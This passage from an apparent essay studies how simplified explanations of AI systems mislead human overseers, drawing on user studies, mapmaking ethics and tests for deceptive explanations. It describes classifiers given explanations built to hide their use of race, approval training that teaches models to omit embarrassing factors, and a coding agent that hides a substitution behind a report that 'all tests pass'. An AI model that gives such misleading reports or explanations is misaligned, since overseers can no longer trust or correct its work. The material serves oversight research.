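Another option is to train a language model to have a particular habit and see whether an explanation method can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in any conversation about the military. They trained 61 models using seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, researchers' tools detected the habits much more easily after some kinds of training than after others.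 Habits mixed into a normal stage of training were often harder to find than habits added afterwards. Habits that a model had picked up by imitating another model were generally much harder to find. A high detection rate may therefore mean only that the habit was easy to find. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's exercise in which agents searched for a motive that the company had planted.

Developers can also build a model so that part of the explanation is exact. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained a language model called Steerling-8B, in which the score for each possible output is a sum of contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder. If the concepts contribute 7 points of a score of 10, the other 3 appear as unexplained, so an overseer can see exactly how much the list of concepts leaves out.

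The concept names may be inaccurate even though the arithmetic is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The contribution of "sports" would be calculated correctly, but an overseer checking for discrimination would still miss the problem. The sum also doesn't show how the model decided that a concept was present. The approach works best when developers build it in from the start of training, so it is of limited help with models already in use.

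## What simplified explanations do to the people who read them

Even an exact explanation is of little use if its reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. Overseers mainly want explanations to help them predict what a system will do and catch its mistakes. An explanation can save them time or improve their judgement of the system, but it can also make them more confident without improving their judgement. Confidence and understanding may feel the same to the reader, so experiments have to measure them separately.

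### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either how much each feature added to the price or only the predicted price. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

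In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-feature model. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

Seeing the model's workings also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that figure stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

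Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and two later experiments were consistent with this. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. People who saw the workings were also better at correcting the model's mistakes if they had estimated every price before seeing the model. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight figures were the worst at predicting the model and made the least accurate price estimates. A shorter explanation was therefore better than a longer one, but neither alerted readers to an apartment that the formula handled badly.

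### Telling persuasion from understanding

An explanation that merely persuades people to agree with an AI system will make them more accurate if the system is usually right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in earlier studies that seemed to show explanations helping. In one of them, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained itself. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it.

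Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

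Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out in the averages. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there themselves. Bansal and colleagues also tried adding an argument for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

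An experiment can separate persuasion from understanding by recording how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Persuasion raises both rates, while understanding widens the gap between them. By this measure, the heat maps that Labarta and colleagues showed to 455 people conveyed very little. People answered "yes" in about 70% of cases where that was correct and 67% where it was not, and their average confidence was 73%.

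The same comparison shows when reviewers catch more errors only because they reject more of everything. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), language models reviewed code changes. With structured evidence about what might be missing, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective changes but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made this comparison for the kinds of explanation that language models provide. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most could not solve. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Each also saw one of the following:

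| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The full trace produced as large a gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as the two-sided arguments did, and even the summary did better than no explanation on both right and wrong answers. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by less than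 four points. With 25 people per condition, each percentage comes from about 100 judgements and could easily be off by five points, so the study can't reliably rank the five conditions.

The study by Palod and colleagues gives a good reason to distrust readers' own ratings of explanations. The researchers asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces, although a different model had written the arguments after the AI had answered. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer. Even so, a developer who chose the type of explanation with the highest ratings would have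 picked the one that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

### Missing steps are hard to notice

Simplified explanations leave things out, and readers are worse at noticing a gap than a false statement. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or made up a detail.

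| Flaw in the reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

The figure for missing steps could be too low, because people were asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and some may have noticed a gap without considering it an error. But trust also fell much less for a missing step than for the other flaws, which suggests many people either did not notice it or did not mind.

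Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, while their trust stayed the same. Park and colleagues estimated from a statistical model that words like "clearly" and "definitely" cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39%, which would reduce a 50% chance to 38%. A summary that drops an AI's hedges could have a similar effect on readers.

### Reviewing an agent's work

Reviewing an agent's work takes longer than judging a single answer, so an explanation's value depends more on how much time it saves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

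In the first study, participants could see the agent's full list of actions, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed. Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive.

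The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised about 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Each increase is only three answers in 23, and the displays came with different tasks. But the comments help explain the order, because people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows a sensible plan without showing whether the agent carried out each step properly.

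The third study compared time, accuracy and confidence between the original display and a new one built around the checklist, which was linked to highlighted passages and screenshots. Hedges' g is an effect size that gives the difference between two averages relative to how much individual scores vary. A value of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Effect size |
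|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The published figures imply that accuracy rose slightly only because people stopped rejecting two right answers, and that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new display, people were faster when they caught an error but more confident when they missed one. These results are uncertain because there were so few participants, and the plausible range for the time saving includes zero.

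Part of the false confidence may come from the checklist's design. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reader saw a green tick.

Overseers can be confident and wrong without any such display. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. People found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 79% of the time.

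The time people spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they had caught the defect. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed them their results from the first three tasks, the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while average confidence hardly changed. An organisation that judged reviews by the reviewers' confidence would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

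Programming skill helped people find the defects, but frequent use of AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Outside the laboratory, reviewers may check less than these participants did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

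### Too much detail, and checks that cost little

These findings don't show that overseers are safer with the full record, since people also missed errors in the long list of actions. Better presentation can help. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about recorded sessions of a coding agent, using either the agent's ordinary logs or a visual version. With the visual version, they were better and faster at following what had happened and finding errors. But someone who is asked where an error is already knows that there is one, so the experiment is better evidence about people investigating a known failure than about people deciding whether to approve a piece of work.

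Giving people evidence to check seems to work better than giving them an argument. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested different kinds of AI help for people checking whether AI outputs were factually correct. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

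People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) let people open the evidence behind an AI's verdict on a claim. They did so in every version of the experiment, but less often when the AI also explained its verdict in words. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is a sensible way to save effort if bad explanations are easy to spot, but it fails when a wrong explanation is convincing.

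Withholding the AI's argument is not enough if people have nothing to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions the AI was unsure about and showed some participants its two most likely answers. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. People therefore gained least on the 76 questions the AI got wrong, where independent judgement was most useful.

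### What a reviewer who makes mistakes can establish

These experiments measure the reader's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues include such mistakes in a mathematical model of reviewing, in the September 2026 paper with the conference-schedule example. In the model, as in that example, a person checks parts of an AI's claim and rejects it as soon as one part fails.

Each check can let a false claim through in two ways. The check may not reveal the error even when the person does it properly, or the person may do it wrongly. If q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, and c is the lowest chance that the person does it properly, then the chance that a false claim passes is at most

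1 − c(1 − q)

This assumes the worst case, in which a check done wrongly always passes. Even a perfect check, with q = 0, can let a false claim through with probability 1 − c, so the reviewer's reliability limits what any single check can establish.

Several easy checks can be better than one thorough check. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers and a person has to confirm the result, with no more than a 5% chance of accepting a wrong one. Repeating the calculation would expose any error, but in the paper's example the person does it properly only 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk. A random test that needs much less arithmetic catches a wrong result only half the time, but the person does it properly about 99% of the time. Five of these tests take the same effort as repeating the calculation and reduce the risk to 3.3%.

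The drawback of the five tests is that they reject more right results. The guaranteed chance of accepting a right result is 91.1% with the five tests and 93.8% with the full calculation. The comparison also depends on how hard each check is for a person, which Zhang and colleagues assumed and did not measure. If the full calculation were half as hard as they assumed, it would meet the 5% target too.

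In this model, an explanation provides no evidence until the reviewer checks something in it. Asking the AI to clarify a point can help the reviewer decide what to check next, but the answer isn't evidence. The reviewer must also choose some checks independently of the AI, for example by drawing them at random from a complete list. If only half the checks are random, the guaranteed chance of catching an error in each round is half what it would be if all of them were, because the checks guided by the AI's answers might catch nothing. A participant in the browser-agent studies noticed the same problem with an agent's citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

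Overseers who can meet these conditions can verify a claim, with a known risk of error, without seeing inside the system and even if the AI is trying to deceive them. As with a rewritten solution, this doesn't tell them how the AI found its answer. The model also doesn't cover claims with no definite truth value.

The condition on the reviewer may be the hardest to meet. The value of c has to hold whatever the AI writes, but Park and colleagues found that confident wording alone made people less likely to report errors. The value can also be very low. In the coding study, people fixed 39% of the silent defects. If each reviewer independently had that chance of catching a defect, it would take six reviewers to reduce the risk of missing it to about 5%. On the hardest task, where people fixed 8%, it would take about 35. The real numbers would probably be higher, because reviewers are likely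 to miss the same defects.

Breaking the work into small pieces doesn't always solve this. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. An organisation could test how reliable its own reviewers are by planting known defects in work that looks finished, as in the coding study.

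## When a simplification becomes a deception

A reader may draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation because they were careless or because its author made that conclusion easy to draw. Mapmakers have long argued about how responsible the author is for such mistakes, since every map contains deliberate errors.

### White lies, blunders and persuasion

In *How To Lie with Maps* (1991), the geographer Mark Monmonier argued that mapmakers have to tell white lies to make a map useful. A mapmaker who tries to tell the whole truth on one sheet usually makes a confusing map. Monmonier wrote in 2005 that map users understand this and trust the mapmaker to pick out what matters.

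*How to Lie with Maps* treats white lies separately from mistakes and persuasion. Levine's *Review of How to Lie with Maps, Third Edition* describes one chapter on the white lies of generalization, another on common errors by professionals and amateurs, and later ones on advertising and political propaganda.

Drawing a road far too wide and moving the railway aside to make room is a white lie, because it doesn't harm anyone planning a drive.

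A blunder is an error that nobody wanted, such as a US government map, shown at a conference in 2026, that got Africa badly wrong. The Map Room's *Lee Schwartz on That Messed Up Map of Africa* (2026) quotes Schwartz, a former Geographer of the State Department, who blames careless use of AI and suspects failings in the institutions that let it through.

Monmonier's examples of persuasive maps include Cold War maps that used the Mercator projection to make the Soviet Union and China look huge and threatening. At latitude φ, this projection stretches lengths by 1/cos φ in every direction, so it enlarges areas by 1/cos² φ. At 60° north, roughly the latitude of St Petersburg, areas look four times as large as they would at the equator. Navigators accept this distortion because a straight line on a Mercator map is a course of constant compass bearing. A map that is an honest tool for navigation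 can therefore be propaganda when shown to voters, so you can't tell whether a map is being used to deceive by measuring its distortion.

A professional-looking map can also deceive. *Unveiling the Visual Rhetoric of Persuasive Cartography* (2025) examined propaganda maps that depict a country or a leader as an octopus. It found distorted areas, distances and angles even on maps with seemingly rigorous projections and neat lines of latitude and longitude. Monmonier warned in an interview quoted by GeoGarage (2018) that the white lies of generalization "might also mask the real lies of the political propagandist".

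### Harley's objection

In 1991 the geographer Brian Harley attacked the idea of white lies in mapmaking. He accused mapmakers of double-speak for calling a map truthful and then saying that it must lie to be so. He argued that they excuse their own distortions as white lies and keep words like "ignorance" and "blunder" for people outside the profession. He thought they were assuming that a map is ethical if it follows the profession's accepted rules. DiBiase recounts in *Practical Geospatial Ethics* that Harley called this assumption the "cartographers know best" fallacy. DiBiase had organised the discussion that Harley was criticising, and accepts part of the blame.

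One of Harley's examples was South African maps that made many Black townships inconspicuous or left them out, much like the 1978 tourist map that omitted the settlement near Bloemfontein. The mapmakers had followed ordinary design practice, and some people blamed negligence rather than deceit. Harley replied that the maps made white supremacy look more legitimate either way.

The South African case is hard to fit into Monmonier's scheme. It was too systematic to be a blunder and too routine to be propaganda, and "white lie" is the excuse Harley objected to. But Harley's charge of complacency is less fair to Monmonier himself. According to DiBiase, in the same 1991 issue of *Cartographic Perspectives*, Monmonier called it unethical for cartographers to risk misleading people when they know how to do better, and proposed six strategies to avoid relying on a single map.

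The journal returned to the subject in 2025 with a whole issue on ethics. In *A Letter from the Guest Editors*, Buckley and Case (2025) explain that they asked mapmakers for real dilemmas instead of theory. The issue offers no code of ethics, and they note that few cartographers have to follow one. The issue is valuable for its cases, several of which show that the size of a distortion has little to do with whether it deceives.

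In *Better Than Good Enough for Government Work*, Dillon recalls being a junior cartographer at the US State Department in the late 1980s. An official wanted a map of hypothetical Soviet missiles to brief a senior policymaker. One missile's range ended just short of a major American base, the most important target on the map. The official said it was close enough. Dillon and the department's weapons experts appealed to an assistant secretary, and the launcher came off the map. Harry Beck's Underground map moved stations proportionally much further, but passengers could still use it to reach their stops. The missile map's error would have been small, but it would have changed the answer to the policymaker's one question, which was what the missiles could hit.

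In 2019, President Trump recognised Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights, and policymakers ordered solid lines around the area on government maps. A solid line on these maps means that the governments on both sides have legally agreed to the boundary. Israel had made no such agreement for any of these lines, so Dillon's office recommended dashed ones. The policymakers overruled it, citing a single earlier exception on the border between India and China. All the lines were in the right place, but the map was misleading because an informed reader would think both governments had agreed to them.

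A distortion can also make a map less misleading. DiBiase teaches a case about a map of areas in Pennsylvania eligible to store low-level radioactive waste. The smallest areas would be illegible if drawn to scale on a small page. Students with a background in cartography are the most likely to suggest marking them with symbols larger than the areas. The exaggerated symbols would inform people living nearby better than the accurate shapes would.

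### Falsehoods that help people understand

Philosophers of science call deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealizations. A standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by assuming that its particles never interact. Real particles do interact, but Sullivan (2024) explains in *SIDEs* that at low pressure and high temperature the interactions barely affect the relationship, and that setting them to zero makes their irrelevance obvious. Physicists can add the interactions back into the equation term by term and see how little each term changes the result. They also know that the law fails at high pressure, where they need a different equation.

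Sullivan contrasts this with a nitrogen pollution model that RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM modelled nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. This shifted blame from highways to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. The gas law and the nitrogen model both contain known falsehoods, but the falsehood in the nitrogen model distorted what people wanted to learn from the model.

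In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher argued that AI explanations can be idealizations too. Some critics say that surrogates such as LIME, the method that imitates a model near one case, give people only an illusion of understanding, because they work differently from the model and don't always match its output. Fleisher replied that the gas law has the same two faults and still helps people understand gases. LIME's falsehoods bring similar benefits. They make the explanation short enough to follow, mark features as irrelevant by setting their influence to zero, and leave out some real influences so that the reader can concentrate on others.

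This defence works better for experts than for most people who receive explanations. Suppose LIME explains a refused loan without mentioning the applicant's other loans. Those loans may have made no difference, or they might have mattered if there had been many more or many fewer of them, and LIME left them out because it concentrates on small changes to the application. The applicant can't tell which is true, whereas a physicist knows why the gas law leaves out interactions. Sullivan objects instead that Fleisher shows what LIME is meant to do without testing whether it succeeds.

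### Sullivan's test

Sullivan proposes a test, called SIDEs, for separating idealizations from deceptive explanations. It has four steps:

1. Decide what the explanation is for, such as helping someone understand a decision or change it.
2. Identify the kind of idealization and why it suits that purpose. For the gas law, the justification is that it distorts only things that make no difference.
3. Choose a rule that captures this justification, and check that the explanation passes.
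4. Check that readers understand what the explanation is for and where it stops being reliable.

An explanation fails if it falls short at any step, or if the steps don't fit together. For the third step, Sullivan considers three rules. The map rule (a mathematical term, not a cartographic one) requires the model b and the explanation e to give the same output for every input x, so b(x) = e(x). The elimination rule requires the model's decision to stay the same when any features the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed, so b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of features and Y is any set of those treated as irrelevant. The probabilistic rule relaxes either of the others, requiring it to hold only with a probability above a chosen threshold.

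Two invented lenders show how the map and elimination rules differ. Lender A's model gives an applicant 10 points for high debts, 1 for a recent house move and 1 for a second bank account, and refuses anyone with 8 points or more. Lender B's model refuses everyone born abroad and approves everyone else. In B's records, all the applicants born abroad have had their bank accounts for less than five years, and nobody else has.

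| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "We refuse people with high debts" | "We refuse people whose accounts are under five years old" |
| Does it match the model's decisions? | Always | For every applicant in the records |
| Does the decision survive removing what the explanation leaves out? | Yes | No, because without birthplace the model has no reason to refuse |

Lender A's explanation falsely implies that house moves and second accounts have no effect on the score. They can add at most 2 points, but that never changes a decision, so the falsehood is as harmless as the one in the gas law. Lender B's explanation matches decisions just as well, but it hides the only thing the model uses. It also fails as advice, because an applicant born abroad who waited until the account was five years old would be refused again.

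Whether an omission is acceptable can depend on the purpose chosen in the first step. Suppose a third model penalises women heavily but would approve a particular woman if she paid off £2,000 of debt. Telling her to pay it off is sound advice, but it conceals the main reason if she asked why she was refused. Sullivan accepts such an omission only if the lender makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining the decision.

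Sullivan concludes that LIME and similar methods probably fail the test. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the model only about 85% of the time. These methods could pass the probabilistic version of the map rule if the threshold were low. But Sullivan thinks even 80% may be too low, and people may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination. The sufficiency test comes close, but it deletes everything outside the explanation at once. In the earlier example of the review "superb, not bad", the explanation "superb" did well on sufficiency. But elimination also requires deleting "not" by itself, and the explanation fails because the model then assigns only a 50% probability to the review being positive. This stricter test soon requires a lot of computation. If an explanation leaves out 20 features, there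 are over a million combinations of them to delete.

### Explanations made to win trust

An explanation like Lender B's could arise by accident, but someone can also produce one deliberately. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. One of its rules marked defendants as risky if they were African American men who paid no rent. They then ran a search for simple rules that imitated the classifier's decisions. These rules could not use race or gender, and they scored higher if they included features that people expect to see, such as previous time in jail, whether or not the classifier relied on them.

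Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw the classifier's real rules. The explanation could imitate the classifier because other features can stand in for race and gender, just as the account's age stood in for birthplace.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out when such an explanation must exist. Call a set of rules acceptable if it contains the features people expect and none of the forbidden ones. Three quantities matter:

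- L is how often the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the model.
- ε_R is how often the best acceptable substitute for the model disagrees with it.
- ε_A is the extra disagreement that comes from requiring the explanation of that substitute to be acceptable too.

Then there is an acceptable explanation that disagrees with the real model at most L + 2ε_R + ε_A of the time. The ε_R counts twice because the proof goes from the model to the substitute and back again. If L is 2%, ε_R is 3% and ε_A is 1%, the total is 9%. An overseer who tolerates 10% disagreement could therefore receive an explanation that meets the standard but hides the use of race. They prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way, so checking fidelity more carefully would not help.

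That experiment depended on someone setting out to mislead, but training a model on readers' approval can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training language models on human approval made their wrong answers more convincing to people.

Training a model on the explanations that raters approve could teach it to leave out embarrassing factors in its decisions. Suppose 60% of a model's explanations mention such a factor, and raters approve 30% of the explanations that mention it and 80% of those that don't. If the developer keeps only the approved explanations, 36% of them mention the factor. If the developer trains the model to match that proportion and repeats the process, the share falls to 17% after the second round and 7% after the third. Nobody asked the model to hide anything, and each rater may just have preferred the explanation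 that sounded more reasonable.

More recent experiments contain parts of this process, but none followed it from start to finish. Training a model on the helpfulness ratings that Palod and colleagues collected in 2026 would reward one-sided arguments, the kind that misled people most often. Kim and Lee trained their 2026 translator to convince a reader, but that reader was another model, so the experiment doesn't show how far people would have been fooled.

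Developers can't solve this by ignoring what readers want. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which studied explanations of why a system flagged a review as fake, warns that explanations that stick closely to the model may be useless to people, while those shaped to suit people may have little to do with what the model did. Readers' approval is good evidence that an explanation is readable, but developers need a separate test of whether it is true, such as elimination, that the raters' preferences can't influence.

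### Intent, inference and the ability to check

In ordinary speech, deceiving someone requires intent. The Map Room's *How to Lie with Maps, Third Edition* (2018) quotes Monmonier's list of what distorts maps: ignorance, greed, ideological blindness and malice. Intent matters because an ignorant author may welcome a correction, while a malicious one will look for a distortion that is harder to find. An overseer who discovers malice should therefore distrust the author's other work too.

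But the author's intent is a poor test of an explanation. The official who called the missile's range close enough may have believed it. A model that learned to omit things because raters preferred it that way may not have anything we should call intent. An overseer usually can't find out what the author intended, and an honest mistake in an explanation can still lead someone to approve a dangerous system.

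A better test is what the reader is likely to infer. It explains why correctly placed lines around the Golan Heights could mislead, and why exaggerated symbols on the waste map would not. The stricter rule for nautical charts rests on the same principle, since it depends on what a mariner would expect. Lakkaraju and Bastani similarly define a misleading explanation as one that leads people to trust a model they should not, or to distrust one they should trust. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) instead measures deception against a reference explanation, but it also considers the reader, by assuming that the reference comes from a method whose behaviour the reader understands.

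This test is practical to run. Developers can show an explanation to people like its intended readers, ask what they conclude about the system, and compare their answers with what the system does.

The main objection is that readers infer things the author didn't claim. Some passengers, for example, read distances off the Underground diagram. Authors can't be held responsible for every inference, but they can reasonably be held responsible for those that affect the decision the explanation is meant to support. By that standard the Underground diagram is slightly misleading, which seems right, since people use it to choose between routes. London could reduce the problem by printing journey times on the diagram.

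One reason to judge a simplification by whether readers can check it is that readers who can check it don't have to rely on the author's honesty or skill. Dillon caught the missile error by measuring the range. An auditor who could run Lender B's model without birthplace would find within minutes that its explanation was misleading. The applicants can't run that test, so the same explanation is much more likely to mislead them.

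However, letting readers check a misleading explanation doesn't excuse it. The navigator of Vestas Wind could have found the reef by moving the view and zooming in, but the chart was still dangerous. If a link to the full record were enough to make a summary honest, an author could put anything in the summary. Readers also can't check some accurate explanations, and that doesn't make those explanations deceptive.

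Whether a simplification is acceptable should therefore depend on what readers are likely to infer from it. It becomes deceptive when its intended readers would probably reach a false conclusion that changes their decision, and its author knew this or could have found out by asking them. The second condition covers both the propagandist and the mapmaker Harley complained about, who follows the profession's rules without looking at the result. It also covers a company that trains a model on approval and never tests what the model's readers come to believe.

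## Choosing how much detail an overseer needs

The amount of detail in an explanation affects what readers conclude from it, and the right amount depends on what they have to decide. Designers of a zoomable map have to choose the level of detail in advance. The map may have to work at every scale from a single street to a whole country, so they decide what appears at each scale and at which scales the drawing must change.

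### Planning a map for every scale

*Mastering Map Scale*, by Brewer and Buttenfield, describes a planning tool called ScaleMaster. It came out of a 2004 class at Pennsylvania State University, where Brewer and seven graduate students designed a reference map readable on a screen at any scale from 1:10,000 to 1:5,000,000. They had government data for scales of 1:24,000, 1:100,000 and 1:2,000,000. To keep the project manageable, they changed only which features appeared and how they looked, not their shapes.

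Each student took one group of features, such as roads or water. In class, Brewer typed in a series of scales and the group criticised the whole map at each one, looking for symbols that were cluttered or faint, or that overwhelmed the rest. The students then revised their own layers, and the group checked the map at different scales in the next class. They repeated this until they were satisfied with the whole map.

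They recorded the result in a single diagram. Each row is a group of features, and the horizontal axis is scale. Bars along each row show which dataset to use at which scales, and letters mark where the design has to change. State roads, for example, were a wide red-and-white line down to 1:38,000, a thinner one down to 1:50,000, and a single black line after that. At about 1:150,000, the map showed only the main rivers. Railways and city areas disappeared after 1:300,000.

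The diagram doesn't set one level of detail for the whole map, because different features stop being usable at different scales. Roads and water from the 1:24,000 data were usable only down to about 1:50,000, while parks and forests from the same data still looked right past 1:200,000. A map at 1:70,000 therefore uses all three datasets. Between about 1:250,000 and 1:700,000, none of the datasets gave acceptable rivers and lakes. Changing the symbols could not fix this, so mapmakers would have to simplify the shapes or find another dataset made for scales in between. Brewer and Buttenfield expect the diagram to change if the data or the map's purpose is different.

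Versions at different scales also have to be consistent. European researchers have worked on databases that link all the versions of an object, so that a correction to the most detailed version carries over to the others. Vestas Wind's chart showed a reef at some levels of detail but not at others.

For practical purposes, a short explanation agrees with a long one if someone who reads only the short version would make the same decision as someone who reads and understands the long one. The two can't contain the same facts, because the short one leaves most of them out. Developers could test for agreement much as Brewer's class tested the map, by picking a version at random, showing it to someone on its own and asking what they would do.

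Mapmakers normally derive less detailed maps from more detailed ones. In one exercise, students did the reverse for railways, using 1:2,000,000 data on maps as detailed as 1:30,000. This worked because railways are fairly straight and the exercise had no strict accuracy requirement. An overseer who asks a model to expand its own one-line summary also starts from a coarse source, and the model may invent the details it adds, so a longer version should come from the log.

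### Four tasks and the changes they tolerate

An explanation that suits one task can be bad for another. In the apartment-price experiments, a short formula helped people predict the model's output but did not help them correct its large mistake. The table lists what four common tasks need from an explanation and which operators are acceptable for each. These judgements are based on the cases in earlier sections, not on an experiment that compared all four tasks.

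| Task | What the overseer needs | Changes that do little harm | Changes that do damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | An argument or evidence they can test | Displacing (rewriting the solution), smoothing away wrong turns | Eliminating a step that the argument needs |
| Predicting future behaviour | The main influences and the cases in which they apply | Eliminating minor influences, simplifying within a known tolerance, merging similar cases | Displacing, because the rewritten steps may not be the system's own |
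| Finding a hazard | The worst result and anything unexpected | Eliminating or merging routine steps, exaggerating the hazard | Merging the hazard with safe results, smoothing away doubts |
| Assigning responsibility | Who did what, in what order, with what information and permission | Adding labels and highlights to a complete record | Merging people or systems, changing the order of events |

An overseer can check an answer using a rewritten explanation, but to predict the model's behaviour, they need to know how it actually reached the answer. If the rewrite hides that the model used a leaked answer key, the overseer will expect the model to do just as well next time, when there may be no key.

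Exaggeration is useful for finding hazards. If an agent deletes a folder in two seconds during a three-hour task, a report may spend half its length on the deletion for the same reason that a map may show a harbour entrance wider than it is: the reader needs to notice both.

An explanation can be simplified least when an overseer needs it to work out who was responsible. Suppose one agent wrongly describes a customer's file as a duplicate, a manager approves a routine clean-up, and a second agent deletes the file. The summary "The system removed a duplicate file" merges these three actions, so nobody reading it can tell who made the mistake. The order matters too, because if the approval came after the deletion, the second agent acted without it.

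### One report at three levels

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to make its payroll program faster. The agent can't find the file of this year's tax rates, so it uses last year's from a backup. It then reports, "The faster payroll program is finished and all 25 tests pass." The report is true if "finished" means only that the program runs, but a manager who read it would probably run the payroll and pay people the wrong amounts. OpenAI found this kind of unreported obstacle in tests of its GPT-6.2 models.

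Here is what the manager should receive instead, written from the agent's log. Bold type marks what must survive at every level.

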